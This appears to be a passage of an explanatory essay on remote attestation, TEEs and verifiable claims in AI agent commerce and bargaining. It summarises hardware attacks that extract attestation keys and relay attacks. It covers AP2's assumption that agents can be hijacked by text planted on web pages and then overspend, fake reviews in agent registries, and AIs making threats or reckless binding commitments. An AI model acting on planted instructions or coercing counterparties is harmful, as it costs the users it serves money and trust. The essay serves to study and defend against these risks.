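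Since 2025, researchers have extracted attestation signing keys from servers with Intel TEEs. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack that extracted a key from a server with SGX, one of these TEEs. A month later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, extracted keys from newer Intel servers, including ones with TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. They built their equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. With an extracted key, an attacker can sign an attestation for any software on any computer, even one without a TEE. One of their forgeries contained a meaningless measurement and still passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust.

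*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost of parts to $159, not counting labour, and made a virtual machine with a backdoor pass remote attestation as a trusted one. Two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, a similar TEE, need no device on the server's memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team behind Mior made a malicious virtual machine's attestations describe a harmless one. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) forged attestation reports with software alone.

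| Attack | TEE | What the attacker needs | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX | Physical access for under 45 minutes, equipment under $1,000 | Outside the scope of protection |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX | Physical access for about 15 minutes, equipment under $1,000 | Outside the scope; no software update can fix it |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX | One brief visit, $159 in parts, control of the server's software | Coordinated disclosure with the researchers |
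| Mior (November 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the BIOS, the software that runs the virtual machines, and a device such as a graphics card | Firmware dated August, further updates for server makers planned for December |

AMD also declined to fix a related physical attack, which its bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* places outside the published threat model. The chip makers' position is consistent, since they designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators keep intruders out. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. One of the systems they broke, BuilderNet, is part of the Ethereum ecosystem and processes millions of dollars in value each month.

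B should therefore treat an attestation from a server in A's own building as little better than A's word if A could gain more than a few hundred dollars by cheating. An attestation from a large cloud provider is much better evidence. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would have trouble getting past these to tamper with the hardware, though an insider would have less. Firmware updates help against Mior, but only if B rejects attestations from servers that have not installed them.

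### A genuine proof from the wrong machine

A could mislead B without forging an attestation. B sends a fresh random number so that A cannot reuse an old attestation, but A could forward the number to a genuine TEE elsewhere and return its answer as if it came from A's own machine. Chuang and colleagues showed a version of this attack with Nvidia's graphics chips by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own.

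Engineers try to prevent such relays by tying the attestation to the encrypted connection that carries it. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this, and none stopped relaying, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol checking which software a server runs but not where the server is.

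One proposed remedy is a second attestation, from the company that runs the building. *Physical integrity* explains why the chip's own signature is not enough. Google publishes its TDX firmware, so anyone could run it on a server in a basement and produce an attestation that looks as if it came from Google's data centre. Under an Intel scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator would sign an identifier specific to the chip to confirm that it has custody of that chip. A small hosting company could do this as well as Google could. When the essay appeared, Intel had published the scheme, but the tools to use it were not ready. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, relies on witnesses to link a chip to a data centre, and some TEE networks already admit only chips on an approved list.

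Such endorsements would defeat someone who extracts a key from a chip at home, since no reputable operator would have vouched for that chip. They protect less against relays, in which A forwards B's question to an endorsed machine. The answer will carry a valid endorsement, but B still needs some assurance that its data goes to that machine.

The same problem arises with reserves, even though no hardware is involved. An insolvent agent could show A a solvent friend's statement and have the friend sign A's random string with the matching key. A can make this risky for the friend by also asking for the purchase contract to be signed with that key, so that the key's owner owes the 100.

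### An issuer that lies

Location endorsements replace trust in a chip with trust in a company, which brings back the question of whether the issuer is honest. An insolvent B gains 120 by deceiving A, so it would pay the custodian up to 120 for a false statement. If d is the chance that someone exposes the lie and L is what exposure would cost the custodian, the custodian has no reason to accept as long as

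d × L ≥ 120.

If the chance of exposure is 50%, a loss of 240 is enough. A custodian with thousands of paying customers has far more than that at stake, but it may also be able to sell hundreds of false statements before anyone catches it. L should therefore be compared with the total bribes it could collect before it is caught.

A custodian that signs a false statement about B's balance may be unlikely to get caught. If B fails to pay, the custodian can claim that B had the money at noon and spent it by one o'clock. A cannot tell a false statement from an outdated one unless an auditor examines the custodian's records. A custodian that guarantees the payment cannot use this excuse, because it has to pay A even if B has spent the money. A then only needs to know that the custodian is solvent.

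Governments can also force an issuer to cooperate. *Physical integrity* notes that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell. If so, a government with power over both the chip maker and the cloud provider could obtain the encrypted data and its key.

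Using several operators helps protect B's results but puts its secrets at greater risk. Suppose each operator has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If B sends the same job to three of them and compares the outputs, a false result goes unnoticed only if all three are corrupt and return the same false output, which has a probability of at most 0.1%. But the chance that at least one corrupt operator handles B's data rises from 10% to 27%.

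### Showing only the good results

B can mislead by showing only selected statements, even if each one is true and comes from an honest issuer. Suppose B's model defaults on a fifth of its debts, so it has only about a 4% chance of passing 14 realistic tests in a row. If B's owner secretly runs 16 such sets of tests and shows only the best, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 51%.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses what happens when the other side suspects that a sender is hiding test results. In the model, the sender commits to a public test and reveals the result. It may then run more tests in secret, up to a limit that only it knows, and disclose whichever results it likes. One example fits a seller whose service may be unreliable. The customer orders nothing if it puts the chance of reliability below 1/3, places a small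 order (worth 2 to the seller) if the chance is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and places a large order (worth 3) if it is at least 2/3.

Suppose the customer starts with an estimate of 1/2 that the service is reliable. The seller does best with a public test that is right two times in three. A pass raises the customer's estimate to 2/3 and earns the seller 3, while a failure lowers it to 1/3 and earns the seller 2. Both results are equally likely, so the seller averages 2.5. A perfect test would earn it only 1.5 on average, because a customer that knew the service was unreliable would order nothing.

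Now suppose half of all sellers can secretly run a second, perfect test. Of every six sellers that fail the public test, two are reliable on average. One of those two can prove its reliability with the second test and win the large order. The other five stay silent, and only one of them is reliable. The customer therefore lowers its estimate that a silent seller is reliable from 1/3 to 1/5, and orders nothing. Even sellers that have no second test, and so have hidden nothing, lose their small orders.

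Sellers and customers would adapt further, but Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the seller its original 2.5 if the customer is uncertain enough about how many secret tests a seller can run.

The seller can still be credible if, for example, everyone knows that it can run exactly three extra tests. It can then run three worthless ones and publish the results, which proves that it isn't hiding any others. A testing service could enforce a known limit by running its tests only in its own TEE, numbering every attempt and allowing each model a fixed number of attempts.

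Credibility can also survive when the sender has no reason to reveal more after any public result. Suppose A is deciding only whether to sell at 100. The best public test of B's model either shows that B won't pay, in which case no further evidence can help B, or raises A's estimate of the chance that B will pay to 80%, which is A's break-even point and enough to get B the deal. Dai and colleagues show that, in at least one equilibrium, B can then do as well as if it had been able to renounce secret tests. Secret tests are a greater danger when better evidence would earn B a larger order or a lower price.

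Where neither condition holds, parties can register tests before running them, so that a missing result is at least visible. Drug companies must register some clinical trials in this way, but enforcement is weak. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials that were due to report results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% met the one-year deadline. They add that companies falsify data less often than they hide it, and that falsification usually brings harsher penalties.

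### How much forgery a deal can bear

A can still profit from proofs that sometimes fail. In the original example, 60% of buyers are solvent, and A spends 80 to supply something it sells for 100. Suppose every solvent buyer shows a proof of funds, and an insolvent buyer manages to forge one with probability f. Out of 100 buyers, A then sees 60 genuine proofs and 40f forged ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a buyer with a proof can pay is

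0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4f).

A breaks even when this equals 80/100, so 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.32f, which gives f = 0.375. A gains from selling if insolvent buyers succeed at forgery less than 37.5% of the time. If they succeed 10% of the time, A expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.04 × 80 = 8.8 per buyer, compared with 12 if forgery were impossible and 0 if it refused to sell.

More generally, if a share p of buyers is solvent, the price is P and A's cost is c, the highest tolerable rate of forgery is

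f* = p/(1 − p) × (P − c)/c.

| Share of buyers that are solvent | Price 90 | Price 100 | Price 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| 60% | 19% | 37.5% | 56% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 75% | No proof needed |

A seller needs very good proofs if its margin is thin and many of its customers are doubtful, but it can accept mediocre ones if its margin is healthy. Two mediocre proofs can also replace a good one. If A asks for both, and forging one doesn't make the other easier to forge, each can fail up to 61% of the time and both will fail together at most about 37% of the time (0.61 × 0.61).

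The size of the deal affects f, because forgers respond to incentives, but it doesn't affect f*, which stays the same if the price and the cost both double. Suppose the amounts are in dollars, and the cost of forging a proof varies among insolvent buyers, spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. A deal worth $120 to the buyer tempts the 12% who can forge a proof for less than that. A deal three times as large tempts 36%. At 3.125 times the original size, where the price is $312.50, the rate reaches 37.5% and A's expected profit falls to zero. A earns most at half that size. If forgery became ten times cheaper, the break-even size and the most profitable size would both be a tenth as large.

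A forger can often spread its costs over many deals. One $120 deal would not cover the $159 of parts used in DDRop, but two would, and a key extracted from a chip works in any number of deals until someone revokes it. A therefore has to compare the cost of forgery with the total a forger could take from all its victims before the key is revoked. The billion-dollar limit that Stephenson and colleagues calculated for secrets in TEEs assumes that the attacker has a large cloud business to lose, which someone with a second-hand server does not have.

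The average forgery rate also doesn't show whether forgeries happen separately or all at once. If a few insolvent buyers each bribe a clerk, A's losses are small and scattered. If someone publishes a way to forge P-256 signatures, every insolvent buyer can pass at once, and A expects to lose 20 per buyer instead of gaining 12. A 37.5% chance of such a break leaves A's average profit at zero, just as a steady forgery rate of 37.5% does. But if A has made a hundred sales relying on that scheme, the break would cost it about 2,000 at once. A can protect itself by capping the total credit it extends on any single type of proof and asking for escrow beyond that.

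## How do today's AI agents use attestations?

Most signatures that AI agents use today concern money. They show that an agent is allowed to spend from someone's account, or that a payment went through. Few show which program an agent runs or how it has behaved.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. Anyone can read the specification and run sample agents that use AP2 to shop. But the samples use stand-ins for the payment companies, and the documentation describes fully delegated purchases as coming "in the near future".

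### Buying a pair of shoes with AP2

The sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe a user who leaves an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. A mandate is open while it only sets limits and closed once it names a particular purchase.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of the shoes, in a women's size 9, from one named shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200, payable to that shop. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
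2. A "trusted surface", which is ordinary software with no language model in it, shows the mandates to the user. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software has them signed.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs the details: one pair, $199, 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key, one for the cart and one for a payment of $199. Both contain the hash of the shop's signed cart, so nobody can use them for a different order.
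5. The user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks that $199 is within the cap and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks that the cart matches the open checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The processor and the shop each sign a receipt.

| Document | Who signs it | What the signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user, or the company that provides the agent | The user approved these limits for this agent's key |
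| Cart | The shop | The shop offers these shoes for $199 |
| Closed mandates | The agent | The holder of the agent's key approved this purchase |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | The payment succeeded or failed |
| Checkout receipt | The shop | The shop accepted or rejected the order |

In the sample data, the company that provides the agent signs the open mandates. The shop therefore relies on that company's claim that the user approved, and has to decide which companies to trust. AP2 also lets users sign with their own credential, in which case the shop has to trust its issuer.

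AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can reliably stop an attacker from hijacking an agent with text planted on a web page, so it requires ordinary code, never a language model, to make every check. A hijacked agent could still try to use the same open mandate for two carts. The rules forbid this, but mainly rely on the code that guards the agent's key to enforce them. Credential providers may also reject the second payment, but don't have to. If neither the code nor the provider stops it, a user who set a $200 cap could pay $398.

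AP2 keeps the user's price limit fairly private. The payment mandates go to the credential provider and the payment processor, while the shop sees only the checkout mandates, which omit the limit. But a shop may act as its own processor, in which case it would see the $200 limit after quoting $199 and could quote that user a higher price next time.

None of these signatures shows that $199 was a good price, that the agent looked elsewhere, or that the shoes will arrive. If B used AP2 to buy computing capacity, A would know that B's owner had authorised the payment, but B still wouldn't know whether A had run its program. (The sample keys also use P-256, the curve that December's disclosures have put in doubt.)

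### Reviews for a fraction of a cent

Agents already make large numbers of payments through another protocol, x402. It settles each purchase on a public ledger in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a fixed value. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating x402's hundreds of millions of settlements as evidence of real trade. An operator can pay itself at almost no cost, because the service that submits a payment covers the ledger's fee, and nothing on the ledger shows whether one party controls both sides. An internet draft, *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026), quotes the study's finding that over a 280-day period about 21% of settlements were fictitious and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked accounts.

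ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible ledgers, describes one registry for agents' identities, one for clients' feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. Those checks could include re-running a job, verifying a zero-knowledge proof or verifying an attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every event in the identity and feedback registries on three ledgers, from the registries' launch in January and February 2026 to 13 May. They also retrieved the files that the records link to, the fees for each record, and x402 payments. They found no confirmed deployment of the registry for independent checks, which was meant to hold the strongest evidence.

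| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged for sharing a first funder | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

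Xiong and colleagues looked for transfers of the stablecoin USDC on Base, made by the method x402 uses within about 100 days. They found none from 93.8% of reviewers, who had written 94.9% of the feedback. This finding is narrower than Hawkins's claim that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never made a payment. Some of these reviewers may have paid in another way, but they gave readers no way to check.

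The registry's summary of an agent's feedback is a plain average, and a reviewer can enter almost any number. If an agent has n records with an average of m, a single new record moves the average to any target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. One record of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Limiting values to 100 would stop that trick, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by adding perfect ratings. Raising an average of m across n ratings to τ would take n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. For an agent with four ratings averaging 80, four more ratings of 100 raise the average to 90, for about one cent in total on Base. The median agent needs only one extra rating to reach 90. The sums at stake are also small. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, though that is still 259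 times the cost of a record.

Many operators seem to have taken advantage of this. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds and flagged groups that shared a source. Unrelated people can share a source, for instance if one platform funds all its users, so the flag alone doesn't prove collusion. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, one after another, which looks automated. Without the flagged feedback, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback.

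All of these reviews come from the accounts that claim to have written them, but an account created this morning has nothing to lose if someone catches it lying. The custodian that vouches for B's reserves would lose customers. Xiong and colleagues recommend, among other changes, that each review refer to a settled payment. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that this won't be enough, because an operator can move the same dollar back and forth between its own accounts and write a review each time. Xiong and colleagues also suggest a deposit that the reviewer forfeits for a false review, which would be a stronger deterrent if someone can establish which reviews are false.

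### Two proposals for stronger evidence

Hawkins argues that existing payment systems check a person's consent, an operator's identity or possession of a key, but never which program is running. If someone secretly modifies an agent, its key still works. Hawkins reports that in August 2026 no deployed system checked an attestation before releasing funds.

Under the draft, an agent would generate its key inside a TEE. Its owner would then sign a permission that names the key, the hash of the approved program, an expiry time and spending limits, and register it in a public log. Before making each payment, the payment service requests a fresh attestation and confirms that the program and key are the approved ones and that the key could never have left the TEE. It also checks that the key signed this payment, that the payment is within the limits, and that the permission is registered, current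 and signed by someone entitled to spend the money. If it can't complete the checks, it normally refuses to pay. A permission with an overall limit must name a single service to track total spending. Otherwise, three services that each enforced a limit of 1,000 could let the agent spend 3,000.

Hawkins warns that this shows only that the approved program is running, not that the program is any good. Hawkins also operates a payment service with a key generated inside an Intel TDX environment, though the service predates the draft and doesn't follow it exactly. Researchers have extracted signing keys from TDX and other TEEs.

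*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract for whole tasks. A buyer announces a job and a maximum price, and sellers submit sealed bids as cryptographic commitments. The lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. If A bids its true cost of 80 and its rivals bid 95 and 110, A wins the job and is paid 95. If A bid 90 instead, it would still be paid 95, but it would lose the job if a rival bid 85. Sharma prefers this auction to free negotiation between unattended agents, partly because it gives sellers no reason to misstate their costs.

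Both sides then sign the contract, the buyer puts the price in escrow, and the seller posts a bond. The seller normally gets paid on delivery, but anyone can challenge the work for a fixed period afterwards. The contract specifies whether a challenge is settled by re-running the task, checking a TEE attestation, checking a proof of inference, or asking a panel of jurors who have money at stake. A successful challenger recovers its costs and gets a small reward from the bond. Without a reward, few would bother to check work that is usually done honestly. The draft describes proofs of inference as practical only for models of up to about a billion parameters, but the systems published in November can handle much larger ones.

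After settlement, the buyer and seller sign a joint record of the job, which is better evidence than a stranger's review. One owner could still operate both agents and record sham jobs, but would have to tie up money in escrow and a bond for each one.

Both drafts are individual proposals. Anyone can submit such a document to the IETF, the organisation that develops many internet standards, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. The IETF has not adopted either as a standard.

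### Agents that learn to commit

Researchers have also studied agents' behaviour outside payments. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents in games where each could gain by failing to cooperate. The agents were small decision-making programs, not language models. In each round, every agent proposed an action for itself, then saw all the proposals and either committed to the joint plan or declined. The environment enforced the plan if all the agents committed; otherwise, each was free to act as it liked.

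In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes cooperation stable. With the payoffs used earlier, two agents that propose cooperation and commit to it get 2 each. An agent that declines to commit ends up in the ordinary game, where both defect and get 1 each. An agent that proposes to defect while the other cooperates also gets 1, because the other won't commit.

Agents still have to discover this by trial and error, which is hard if they treat the others as part of the environment. Zhu and colleagues' training method instead calculates how a change in one agent's proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. Each agent pursues only its own reward, and in the decentralised version it must estimate how the others decide. In several such games, agents trained this way earned more than agents that learned independently, agents that could contract to pay each other, and agents with a mediator.

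No agent had to reveal its code, which is an advantage over the programs that read each other's. But the environment enforced every joint commitment perfectly and without overhead, as an ideal Airlock would, so the agents never had to judge whether a commitment was binding.

### Do language models believe an attestation?

Language models that bargain inside a TEE do have to make that judgement, because they cannot sense where they are running. Bottazzi and Park tested how the models make it, with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA also has a programme, Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify claims on people's behalf.

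Bottazzi and Park had earlier let language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, with negotiations that stayed secret unless the players reached a pact. They expected this to produce more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. They suspected the models didn't recognise this protection, so they designed a simpler experiment to find out.

In the new experiment, a model acted for an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for the full technical details of the invention. The prompt explained Stephenson and colleagues' proposal for bargaining inside a TEE. The experiment had four versions. In one, the prompt stated that the model was not in a TEE, and in the other three, it stated that the model was. Two of those three also required the model to run an attestation check before answering, which passed in one version and failed in the other.

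Ten models each handled ten inventions five times in every version, a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test, scored how much of the secret detail each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). These are the averages:

| Model | Told it is not in a TEE | Told it is in a TEE | Told so, and check passes | Told so, and check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
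| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
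| All models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A bare claim of safety raised disclosure by 0.14 on average, and a passing check added only another 0.02. That small average hides large differences. Seven models disclosed more after the check passed, and three disclosed less. To compare them, Bottazzi and Park calculated an index,

E / (|C| + |E|),

where C is the change caused by the claim and E is the further change after a passing check. Grok 3 scored 0.97, because it ignored the claim and responded only to the check. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09, because the claim had already persuaded it. GPT-4o scored −0.81, because a passing check made it more secretive.

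Every model disclosed less after a failed check than when the prompt openly stated that the model was not in a TEE. That is reasonable, since a failed check suggests that someone is lying about the environment. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise signs of danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

The second half of that conclusion may be too strong. The version with a passing check and the version with a failing one differed only in the result, and all ten models disclosed more when the check passed. The version without a check also lacked the instruction to run one. GPT-4o may have become more guarded because the instruction made it think about security, and a passing result may then have reassured it only partly.

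The attestation was also simulated. The models received a short statement that the check had passed, with no signature to examine. Anyone who controls a model's input can write such a statement, so a cautious model has reason to discount it. But a bare claim is even easier to write, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed far more based on the claim alone. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may weigh the evidence better.

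A developer can have ordinary software, rather than the model, check the attestation's signature and measurement, and give the model the secret details only if both are valid. AP2 similarly has ordinary code check every mandate. With this setup, GPT-5.2, which revealed almost half of the details after a failed check, would have had none to reveal. But the software can't make a model share the details after a check passes, and an inventor whose agent stays as guarded as GPT-4o did in that case may lose the sale.

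## Who can lose when claims become provable?

In the original deal between A and B, proof of solvency hurts nobody. In other settings, proof can hurt people who would rather have kept quiet, targets of threats, outsiders to the bargain, and honest parties who cannot get an attestation.

### Refusal as a confession

If A asks B for a zero-knowledge proof that B's reserves are at least 100, the proof reveals nothing else about them. Some advocates of verification argue that refusing such a harmless check amounts to a confession, because if the check protects every secret a party has good reason to keep, only bad reasons to refuse remain. They apply this argument to companies, governments and AI systems, which they think have no right to privacy, but not to private individuals.

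The reasoning behind unravelling works just as well against individuals. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes a US car insurer that cut premiums by up to 25% for drivers who let it monitor their driving. Once most careful drivers accept, the insurer can assume that those who refuse are careless, and the discount becomes a penalty for refusing. A company testing iris scanners across the city of León in Mexico expected everyone to join eventually, because opting out "puts more of a flag on you".

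Privacy law has mostly tried to give people control over their information. Peppet objects that anyone who can release a record can also come under pressure to release it. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't remove that pressure, because it proves exactly what an insurer wants to know.

Banning the question doesn't help much, because people with good news volunteer it. One of Peppet's students learned that another job applicant was telling every interviewer that she didn't want children in the next five years, which put pressure on the other women to say the same. Rules against disclosure can work. US rules stop banks from publicising the results of official examinations, since good reports would draw customers away from weaker banks that might otherwise have survived. But forbidding people to talk about themselves would be hard to justify, and they might find other signals anyway.

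Peppet thinks a ban on using the information is more likely to work. For example, a 2008 US law bars health insurers from using genetic information. Suppose one person in ten has a gene that raises their expected medical costs from $1,000 a year to $11,000. If insurers can't use test results, everyone pays $2,000. If they can, nine people pay $1,000 and the tenth pays $11,000. The total is the same, so proof only moves money from the person with the gene to the other nine. Before taking the test, most people would probably prefer the certain $2,000.

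A similar rule would do harm in A and B's case. If A had to ignore proof of solvency, it would again put the chance of payment at 60% and refuse to sell, and the expected gain of 24 would disappear. A ban on using a fact therefore makes most sense when the fact changes who pays but not whether the deal is worth making. It also works best if people can't easily leave. If healthy people can go without insurance, a premium of $2,000 may drive some of them away and raise the price for the rest.

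Bans on using certain information in decisions, such as genetic data, are hard to enforce because outsiders rarely know what a decision was based on. Software could make enforcement easier. For example, an insurer could set its prices with a published program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and remote attestation would show that the program never reads genetic data. The program might still use other data that closely correlates with it.

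Another option is to make a fact impossible to prove. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, mentions the mandatory secret ballot, which protects voters from threats because they cannot show anyone how they voted. Peppet cites a proposal for officials to keep encrypted diaries that even they cannot open during their lifetimes, so nobody can infer anything about the contents from an official's refusal to hand one over.

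The argument that refusing to prove a claim amounts to a confession is more convincing for companies than for people. But even a company may refuse because it lacks the proof or, like the army with a weak point, fears what the other side will do with it. Its refusal is still evidence that it has something to hide, and that evidence is stronger when the check really is cheap, common and harmless.

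### Threats that the victim can verify

Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he is telling the truth when he says he won't go above $16,000. The seller can accept that price or lose the sale.

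Schelling points out that the seller can defeat this trick by finding the third party and paying them a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A program that holds the $5,000 and has no procedure for releasing the buyer would prevent this, and remote attestation would let the seller check that the program is running.

The same tools can support threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses, the advertisements would only waste Alice's money, so he has some reason to think she is bluffing. But if Alice has put the $100 into a program that will buy the advertisements automatically if he stays, Bob can verify that she isn't bluffing.

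*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) acknowledges that commitment is useful for threats as well as promises. It hopes that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains will largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train will still be evenly matched. That doesn't always happen. Suppose A and B will split the gain of 40 equally if neither binds itself, A can bind itself to charge at least 115, and B can bind itself to pay at most 85. The gains, with A's first, are:

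| | B stays flexible | B binds itself to 85 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 20, 20 | 5, 35 |
| A binds itself to 115 | 35, 5 | 0, 0 |

If A binds itself first and B finds out, B does best to accept 115 and keep 5. If B went first instead, it would gain as much as A does here. If they have to decide without seeing each other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each binds itself 75% of the time. Each then gains 8.75 on average, whether it binds itself or stays flexible, and they miss the deal 56% of the time. If neither had been able to bind itself, each would have gained 20.

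### The race to commit first

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warns that agents that care only about consequences may rush to bind themselves. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect the other side to give in, so each gains by committing first, even if it would have chosen a better commitment after thinking longer.

This can go wrong even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo's post describes two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different mathematical definitions of a fair split. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war. A and B could make a smaller version of this mistake. Suppose a rival really has offered B the capacity at 110. A thinks they should split the whole gain of 40, so it binds itself to refuse any price below 100. B thinks they should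 split only the 30 that the deal adds to its outside option, so it binds itself to refuse any price above 95. B then buys from the rival, and A and B together end up 30 worse off than if they had made a deal.

People rarely carry out ruinous threats, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs might be different. People can't commit themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AI might do so by changing its code, and reputation may restrain powerful AIs less than it restrains people. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and describes the post's claims as "weakly held". *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in 2025 that an agent could escape the other side's influence by not simulating it until the agent had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thinks the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two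 demands from escalating into disaster.

In a June 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni treats the timing of commitments as part of the bargain. Before two agents bargain, each can bind itself fully or partly, spend time preparing, or open and close the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments. They start bargaining once each knows which program the other has committed to. Each agent's program determines what it demands and what it does if the demands are incompatible.

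An agent might close its communication channel to protect itself while it prepares. Suppose A wants to commit to a sophisticated program but can't yet do so in a way that B can verify. B might use the delay to commit to demanding 85. If A shows that it won't learn of any such commitment, B knows that committing can't make A give in. Schelling described the same advantage for a bargainer who is known to be unreachable. The danger is that B may close its channel too, and both may then commit blindly because neither will read an attestation proving that the other is already bound.

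DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other or that the agents reach an equilibrium. This matters because a clash is most likely when each side wrongly expects the other to give in. The model does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It also leaves out reputation, which gives A and B a reason to restrain themselves if they expect to trade again.

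### Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements

A could make its commitment conditional by demanding 115 unless B has also bound itself, in which case A will accept 100. If B does the same in reverse, they trade at 100. But A still has to decide what to do if B has unconditionally bound itself to 85. If A gives in, it rewards B for being rigid, and if A refuses, they lose the deal.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may favour cooperation. Bob would never sign a contract that let Alice threaten him. But if Alice wants to threaten Bob and has a commitment device that doesn't need his signature, she will use it.

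Another approach is to accept that demands will sometimes clash and make the clash less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever their original strategies were, and sometimes leaves someone better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two assistants schedule a meeting between the people they represent. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0.

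The assistants can instead use programs that first work out what their original strategies would do. If those strategies agree on a slot, the programs choose it. If the strategies clash and both programs have the same fallback, the programs choose slot 3. Each person then gets 1 instead of 0, and neither assistant has to lower its original demand.

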